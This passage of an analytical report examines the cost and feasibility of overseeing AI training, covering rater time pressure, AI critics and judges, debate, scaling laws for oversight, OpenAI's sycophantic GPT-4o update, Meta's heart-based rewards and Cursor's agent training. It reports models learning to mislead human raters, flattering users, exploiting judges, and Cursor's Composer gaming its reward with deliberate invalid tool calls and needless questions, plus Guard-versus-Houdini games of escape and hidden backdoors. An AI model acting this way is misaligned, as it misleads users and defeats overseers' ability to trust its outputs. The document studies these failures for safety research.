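A developer can get judgements faster and for less money by giving raters less time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US workers who do data work for AI and interviewed 15 in depth. They include people who rate search results for Google. Some employers give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given estimates said the time was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

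These answers show what workers think of their conditions, but not how many ratings were wrong as a result. The survey comes from organisations that campaign for better conditions, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to take part. Still, raters are better placed to know whether they had time to check an answer than a developer who sees only the finished rating.

The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Unpaid waiting gives workers a reason to hurry through tasks when they are available.

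Higher pay does not necessarily bring more time. In 2026 Bianet reported on a communications expert, under the pseudonym Victoria, who evaluated a leading AI company's model through an intermediary. She said the client sharply cut the time for each task soon after she started, and withheld pay for work that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks combined. Her account agrees with the survey, but the testimony of one anonymous contractor cannot show how common such cuts are.

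Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive monitoring of workers' screens. The settlement does not establish whether the claims were true. Mercor requires its contractors to install software that tracks their time, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A spokeswoman said the software also helps stop contractors from using AI to criticise the AI's answers, and that the company had caught some people doing so. In those cases the developer paid for an expert's opinion but received an AI's, at perhaps a thousand times what an AI judge would have cost.

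Time limits save the most money when a developer buys many judgements. Cutting a review from 30 minutes to 15 would save $277 million if experts judged all ten million attempts in the illustration, but only about $30,000 if they judged 1,100. A developer that relies on a small random sample would save little by hurrying the reviewers. It could give them three hours for each of the 1,100 attempts and pay $366,000, less than 0.5% of what the long attempts cost to make.

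## Whether more time, assistance or AI judges produce a stronger overseer

A three-hour review is worth paying for only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad by the end. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity to oversee its AI from the oversight it achieves, which can be lower because of cost or negligence. If companies know how to judge an agent's work but choose not to, the obstacle is money. But if nobody can judge the work no matter how much time and help they get, a bigger budget will not satisfy the amplified-overseer condition.

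### Judging in a hurry

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on misled raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and asked people to judge the models' output before and after RLHF. The question-answering model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program, and could run it and write tests.

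These evaluators worked under time limits that did not apply to the ratings used in training. For the questions, one reward model was trained on untimed judgements of similar arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, the model received a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong work they accepted, before → after RLHF |
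|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly improved correctness, but the share of work that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The question-answering model learned to invent convincing statistics and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own. Some wrong programs passed all of these tests.

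The reward for programs correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts did with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63). But the evaluators checked a program with two or three simple tests, and training produced programs that satisfy people who check that way.

Time pressure probably contributed to the errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes and used all of it. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show how many errors a longer review would have prevented.

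Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. It also left the passage out of the reward model's input. Since the model could rarely work out the answer and the reward model could not check it, training mostly rewarded the model for making its arguments sound good.

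Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but removed the passage again, accuracy ended up little better than chance.

The rerun covered only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluation, but it still leaves the original figures as weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Together, the two studies are better evidence that a judge needs the relevant information, because extra time would not have helped a reward model without access to the passage.

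Other work suggests the underlying problem is real. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of a model's answers that evaluators gave the top rating rose greatly, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

More time also does little to help raters who have no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of ratings used for RLHF. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing raters carefully than by giving the same raters more time, although the flips alone do not show which verdict was right.

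### Critics

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an AI critic built at OpenAI to help human raters find mistakes in code. To get training examples with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. Other critiques of the same code could then be credited for finding the bug.

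CriticGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT, had a median of five years of Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. At $111 an hour, such a review would cost $93. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

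Contractors wrote more thorough reviews with the AI critic's help than they did alone. These reviews were no more thorough than the critic's own, so in this experiment the contractors mainly improved its reviews by removing some of the nonexistent bugs it had reported.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers in which it flagged a problem. However, CriticGPT had been trained to criticise only code, and most of these answers were not code.

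An ideal test would be to train one model on ratings made with the critic and another on ratings made without it, then compare the two. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but pointed out that a critic can introduce consistent errors, which training may amplify.

### Combining people with an AI rater

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers tested a less ambitious kind of help on a narrower problem. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and adopted the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

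The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and quotations.

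This improvement is fairly cheap. Each of the 280 sentences gets about 5.5 assisted ratings, which take about 104 hours in total at 14.8 ratings an hour. At $15 an hour, which a similar study paid in 2026, the ratings cost $1,560. They remove about 69 of the AI's errors, at a cost of $23 per error. Spread over the whole collection, the cost is 81 cents per sentence.

People did better when they saw less of the AI's opinion. If it showed them its reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence, they were right more often when the AI was right, but they also repeated its mistakes. The researchers also tried a one-turn debate, in which raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Raters did no better with the debate than without help, possibly because they ignored both arguments.

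The benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Raters in this round, with and without help, averaged 13 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the first round, so extra time as well as practice may explain part of the improvement.

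*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger study from 2026, found less benefit. It covers 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan is safe and whether a model is being deceptive. Each human verdict was a majority vote among three people recruited online. In one form of help, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

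Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. These averages hide two large effects in opposite directions. The table compares these effects with the effect of showing evidence in DeepMind's study, where the figures are for individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences.

| Help | Human accuracy when the AI was right | Human accuracy when the AI was wrong |
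|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (*Human-AI Complementarity*) | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
| Candidate answers (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*) | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Divided questions (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*) | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. Human accuracy rose by 7.3 points on those, which added 4.8 points to the overall average, but fell by 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which took away 5.6, for a net loss of 0.8 points. The loss matters more for oversight than the gain, because a person adds most by catching what the AI misses. On unsafe plans in one dataset, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the divided questions.

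The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of these changes. The raters were also not experts. But neither choosing from several answers nor spending much longer on a question reliably made them more accurate. When the AI's top answer was wrong and another answer was right, raters who chose from the list rarely picked the right one, and did so 11% of the time on a test of deception.

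People without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so choosing the better verdict every time would have given 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using either the person or the model alone, whichever was better overall. A better overseer is evidently possible here, but paying for both a person and an AI does not automatically produce one.

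### Debate and the widening gap

In a typical debate, two AIs defend opposite answers over three rounds before the judge picks a winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A debate takes six speeches and a verdict instead of just a verdict, so it costs at least several times as much as asking an AI judge directly.

Whether debate helps a judge depends on whether the debaters have information the judge lacks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people judged answers about a text. Short debates did not help when the judge had access to the same information as the debaters, but debate did better than advice from a single AI when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. The paper's own experiments suggest that people correct their judgments after reading a debate, while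 AI judges weaker than the debaters do not. If that holds more widely, developers cannot save money by replacing the human judge with a small model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about AI judges. It compares debate with showing only the answer and with consultancy, in which one AI advises the judge without an opponent. In some earlier studies the consultant had to argue for a false answer, which made debate look better, but this experiment drops that requirement. The critic also acts more as a checker of the answer than as an advocate for an assigned side, which may help explain why the two papers disagree.

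A judge may become less useful during training as models learn to persuade it. Debate can reduce this problem without removing it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with an AI in place of the human rater. The rewards came from a weaker AI judge that did not change during training, and models trained through debate hacked the reward less than models trained with ordinary RLAIF. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge.

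Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured what happens as the overseer falls further behind the AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to escape oversight. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a deliberate flaw in a program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. In Debate, the Guard is the judge.

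They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. A difference in general ability affects ratings more in some games than in others, so Engels and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each game.

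They then calculated what would happen if developers closed a large gap in several steps, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 9.4% in Wargames and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate rate is high partly because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates. Success rates were lower for larger gaps.

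These games are crude models of oversight. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because they more often produced a flaw that worked, but the working flaws were no harder to detect. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Guards did better, but stronger Houdinis did hardly any better. The results are still a reason for concern about overseers built from older, weaker models. They are less relevant to Christiano's proposal, in which the assistants are as capable as the agent and do far more thinking than it did.

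### AI judges

An AI judge costs a few cents and can grade every attempt. But it may be no better than the agent at telling good work from bad, so developers give it written guidance or more computation.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first learns from answers that it has revised to follow written principles, such as honesty. It then judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and a reward model learns from these judgments. A few pages of human writing can thus influence millions of ratings. The principles describe what the judge should look for, but a judge that cannot recognise a false claim will violate a principle of honesty without noticing.

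Rubrics give more specific guidance for each task. A rubric that takes an expert four hours to write at $111 an hour costs $444. If the agent attempts the task 64 times in each of five training runs, the expert's time costs only $1.39 per attempt. But the agent also gets 320 chances to find an answer that meets the criteria without being good.

Even rare errors by the judge can matter in such a search. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. If the agent makes 64 bad attempts at a task, the chance that at least one passes is

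1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%.

Training then makes answers like that one more common. Something similar probably happened in Wan and colleagues' experiments with computer tasks, where one judge's acceptance rate rose about six times as much as the checking program's.

Developers can also let a judge think for longer, or take the majority verdict of many tries, as DeepMind's fact-checker did. Taking the majority reduces random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If each independent try has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 51 tries is right about 93% of the time, at 51 times the cost of a single try. On a question where each try has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 7% of the time, which is worse than a single try.

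A different AI may not supply the missing judgement either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes. Both were wrong on about 25% of the test questions, compared with about 13% expected for judges of their accuracy if their errors were independent. Either model and the human vote were both wrong on 21–22%. The human vote was therefore a better second opinion than another AI, even though people were no more accurate overall.

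AI judges look weakest on open-ended research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, repeated the test in November with newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it.

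With only 92 pairs, random guessing will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. But the models fall well short of human judgement, and the newer ones did not close the gap, although they are much better than their predecessors at most other work.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that, in research tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, models preferred their own output to better work by people. During training, a judge with this preference would reward an agent built from the same model for producing what it already produces.

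### Work that nobody can judge

Some sceptics think better judges will fail for a more basic reason. Byrnes thinks even a single plan may be beyond a person's understanding. If so, a reviewer who is paid to spend more time on the plan would still lack the concepts needed to understand it.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader says that checking a result in mathematics is easier than finding it, but that outsiders struggle to judge an expert's work in philosophy and long-term strategy. Another replies that people can test whether a strategy achieves its goals, for instance in simulated exercises. Such testing helps with plans that give results soon and can fail safely, but not much with a plan whose failure would be irreversible.

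Christiano's answer relies on the overseer's extra time and capable assistants. If the agent uses a concept that no person has heard of, the assistants can explain it in terms of simpler ones and propose experiments. A commenter similarly suggests rewarding an AI only if a simulated human understands its explanation well enough to repeat the experiments. An AI presumably builds a new concept from older ones, so the reviewer may be able to trace it back to them.

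This answer requires assistants that are both capable and trustworthy. Assistants that come from the same model as the agent probably know what it knows, but they may also share its blind spots or its reasons to mislead people. DeepMind's researchers warn that a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage the rating process. A developer can instead use an older model that it trusts more, but then the overseer falls behind the agent, as Engels and colleagues describe. Setting assistants against each other may expose some deceptions if at least one reports what the others conceal.

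An explanation can also be persuasive without being correct. The raters who saw Sonnet's reasons for each candidate answer caught fewer of its errors than the unaided raters did. Assistants would have to produce evidence that the reviewer can check separately, such as a quotation, a test or a calculation. For some plans, it may not be possible to do this at a reasonable length.

For factual claims and short programs, the evidence suggests that cost is the main obstacle, since people and AIs together can find more errors at a price companies can afford. For deception, unsafe plans and research proposals, feasibility is at least as serious a problem as cost. The help researchers have tried on those tasks often made little difference or did harm, and spending more on the same methods would not change that. However, none of these experiments tested an expert who had three hours and three hundred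 queries to capable assistants. They show that cheap versions of amplified oversight often fail, but do not establish whether Christiano's expensive version would work.

### When an AI judge meets the condition

A developer does not need an AI judge that always agrees with the amplified overseer. Let J(a) be the judge's rating of an action a, and A(a) the deliberated approval. Training on J loses nothing compared with training on A if

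𝔼[J(a) − A(a) | e] = 0, for every action a and any evidence e that the agent has.

The agent must be unable to predict whether the judge will rate an action too high or too low. If the overseer's ratings also match the action's true value on average, the judge satisfies the amplified-overseer condition.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers, a good answer has an 80% chance of a reward and a bad one has a 20% chance. These errors break the equation by narrowing the gap in expected reward, but the agent still does best by giving good answers. If a judge is right about 99% of answers but always accepts a certain kind of invented citation, an agent that discovers this can earn a full reward on every task without doing any of them properly. The judge's accuracy then collapses as more answers use the trick.

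To come close to being an overseer stronger than the agent, a judge must see everything relevant that the agent saw, and its mistakes must remain hard to exploit after the agent has trained against it. A judge weaker than the agent can sometimes do this if it checks evidence instead of trusting the agent's account. If the judge shares the agent's blind spots on a task, both may be wrong without any intent to deceive, and a stronger overseer has to correct them.

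The judge would ideally recognise these cases and ask for help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that Sonnet's stated confidence was only a moderate guide to whether its answer was correct. Between one of its correct answers and one of its wrong ones, Sonnet had given the correct answer higher confidence about 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

DeepMind's fact-checker had a better measure of confidence, for a single task, but people still never reviewed many of its errors. It made about 236 mistakes. About 111 were in the 280 sentences sent to human reviewers, and the other 125 were in sentences the AI was confident about. Even if the reviewers had corrected every mistake in the sentences they received, total accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

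## What developers did when user signals and careful review disagreed

Paying for careful review helps only if the developer acts on it. In April 2025, OpenAI had data showing that users liked a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but some of its own testers had warned that something was wrong. OpenAI released the version anyway, withdrew it within days, and then published an unusually detailed account of the decision.

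### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The choice and weighting of these rewards shape the model's behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before a launch, the company runs automatic tests and safety evaluations, and experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". It also runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to see how they react.

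In April 2025 this process went as follows:

1. Engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data, changes to the chatbot's memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down.
2. Together, OpenAI believes, these changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
3. The automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests for launch measured sycophancy.
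4. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
5. The users in the A/B test liked the new version, and OpenAI decided to launch it.
6. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

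Two changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs-up reward. If developers give the thumbs-up reward a weight of 0.3, flattery gains 0.15 and loses 0.2, so training still favours honesty. Training also favours honesty if there is no thumbs-up reward and another change reduces the loss on the main reward from 0.2 to 0.1. With both changes, flattery gains 0.15 and loses only 0.1, so training favours flattery.

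Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the same decision in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that the version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and that it validated users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

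If those employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, the company put users' reactions first. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, considers this the biggest mistake of the episode.

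The testers had experience and time, but they were not an amplified overseer. They relied on their impressions and had no measurement to compare with the A/B test results. A cheap automatic test might have been enough to resolve the disagreement, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI had already admitted in a shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the two statements together, the company promised to:

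- treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- value hands-on testing more in the final decision
- consider an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try new versions early
- give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses their feedback
- let users choose between several personalities
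- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

After users complained, OpenAI withdrew the absurdly flattering version within days. It restored a March version, known as GG, as the default, though GG had also flattered users, to a lesser degree. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

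In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. It later retired GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The company has consulted 170 mental-health professionals and, more recently, over 80 licensed experts, who helped it build a new test of how models respond to people in distress. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions.

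OpenAI evidently kept its promise to measure sycophancy, and it paid experts to help with related tests. It also let users choose the chatbot's personality. Its promise to block launches is harder to check, because companies rarely announce that they have held back a model. Neither Hill and Valentino-DeVries nor Digital Trends mentions a version that users liked but OpenAI rejected because testers objected.

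### Pressure to bring users back

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because the company's researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations and saw no reason to count users. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks this share because people return to a chatbot they find useful.

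People can also return to a chatbot that does them no good. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes frequent use a doubtful sign of benefit, though it does not prove that heavy use caused harm, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

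The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT could encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not act on the suggestion for months, until it learned how severely some users had been affected.

Users then complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

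These memos are good evidence that competition pushes OpenAI towards what users like, but they do not show that the company changed its training rewards in response. A chatbot can attract users by being faster or more accurate. OpenAI also released GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o even though some users were attached to the older model.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

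| Participants' rating | Effect of affirming replies |
|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 9–15% higher |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | 13% higher |
| Trust in the AI's ability and integrity | 6–9% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 25–62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10–28% lower |

Training on the first three rows will make the last two worse. An overseer who also considered the other person in the dispute would presumably rate many of the affirming replies lower.

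The experiments compared flattering replies with ones that disapproved of what the participants had done, and had no neutral option. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. Its 500 participants talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

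In a longer experiment with 1,364 people, some discussed personal matters with one assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks, and the rest had no chatbot. By the end, the group with the flattering chatbot was nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is small, but a thumbs-up at the end of a pleasant conversation could not reflect it.

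About 15% of ChatGPT chats seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document. The New York Times reported on the document, and Faisal (2026) summarizes that report in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*.

Users do not dislike all flattery equally, however. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) distinguishes uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and reports that some aspects of sycophancy are associated with more trust and intention to use a chatbot, and others with less. This may help explain why HH did well in the A/B test and then annoyed OpenAI's most vocal users. A developer that trains on users' reactions could learn to remove the flattery that annoys people and keep the flattery they enjoy.

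Cheng and colleagues think training for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that much of the problem starts before models are trained on preferences. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training, with three measures of sycophancy. When the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

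These models learned from fixed datasets of compared answers, so the results provide little evidence of how a strong reward for live thumbs-ups would affect a model. But they suggest that a developer cannot get rid of flattery just by ignoring users' ratings. If the model already flatters people when reinforcement learning begins, the overseer has to recognise and penalise it.

### Heart reactions at Meta

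Meta has published the clearest measurements of what happens when a developer trains on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on the hearts that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly for commercial reasons, since hearts were more strongly associated with user retention than thumbs-ups were. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point rise in the heart ratio on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

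Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict whether a message would get one. They combined it with two reward models trained on experts' judgements, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). They compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million real prompts each.

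| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million messages. To get them, Meta would have had to accept a considerably lower score from the reward model that represents its experts. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

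The table includes the word "bye" because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

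In this case the experts' judgement limited the influence of the user signal. Han and colleagues preferred the version that gave predicted hearts less weight because it lost little helpfulness, and they advised against using predicted hearts alone to decide on a release. OpenAI had also kept a main reward alongside its thumbs-up reward. Both companies added user signals to better ones, and in both cases the result depended on how much weight the user signals got.

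### Cursor's coding agent

A programmer has better reasons to reject an AI's bad work than someone chatting with it about a quarrel, since the program has to run. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how programmers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a five-hour cycle in which Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then runs automatic tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases the result.

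In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and the delay before a response by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may accumulate them.

Composer also learned two ways of cheating. One was to make invalid tool calls on purpose. Composer has to call a tool in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. If the chance of success is q, a genuine attempt scores 2q − 1 on average, while a discarded one scores 0. An invalid call therefore gives a higher average score whenever q is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting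 invalid calls as failures.

The second trick was to ask unnecessary questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask the user for clarification when an edit was risky. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

An older Cursor product deliberately uses the same incentive. Cursor Tab suggests the programmer's next change and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, its expected reward is

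0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore make no suggestion when p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Making no suggestion is useful when a tool would otherwise interrupt someone who is typing, but much less useful when someone has asked an agent to do a job.

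Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulated task just earns the model a higher score, while people trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each attempt works somewhat like a bug report. This is plausible for an agent that keeps asking pointless questions. But even in that case, Cursor says it caught the problem through its own monitoring, and a company that watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

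### Errors that users cannot see

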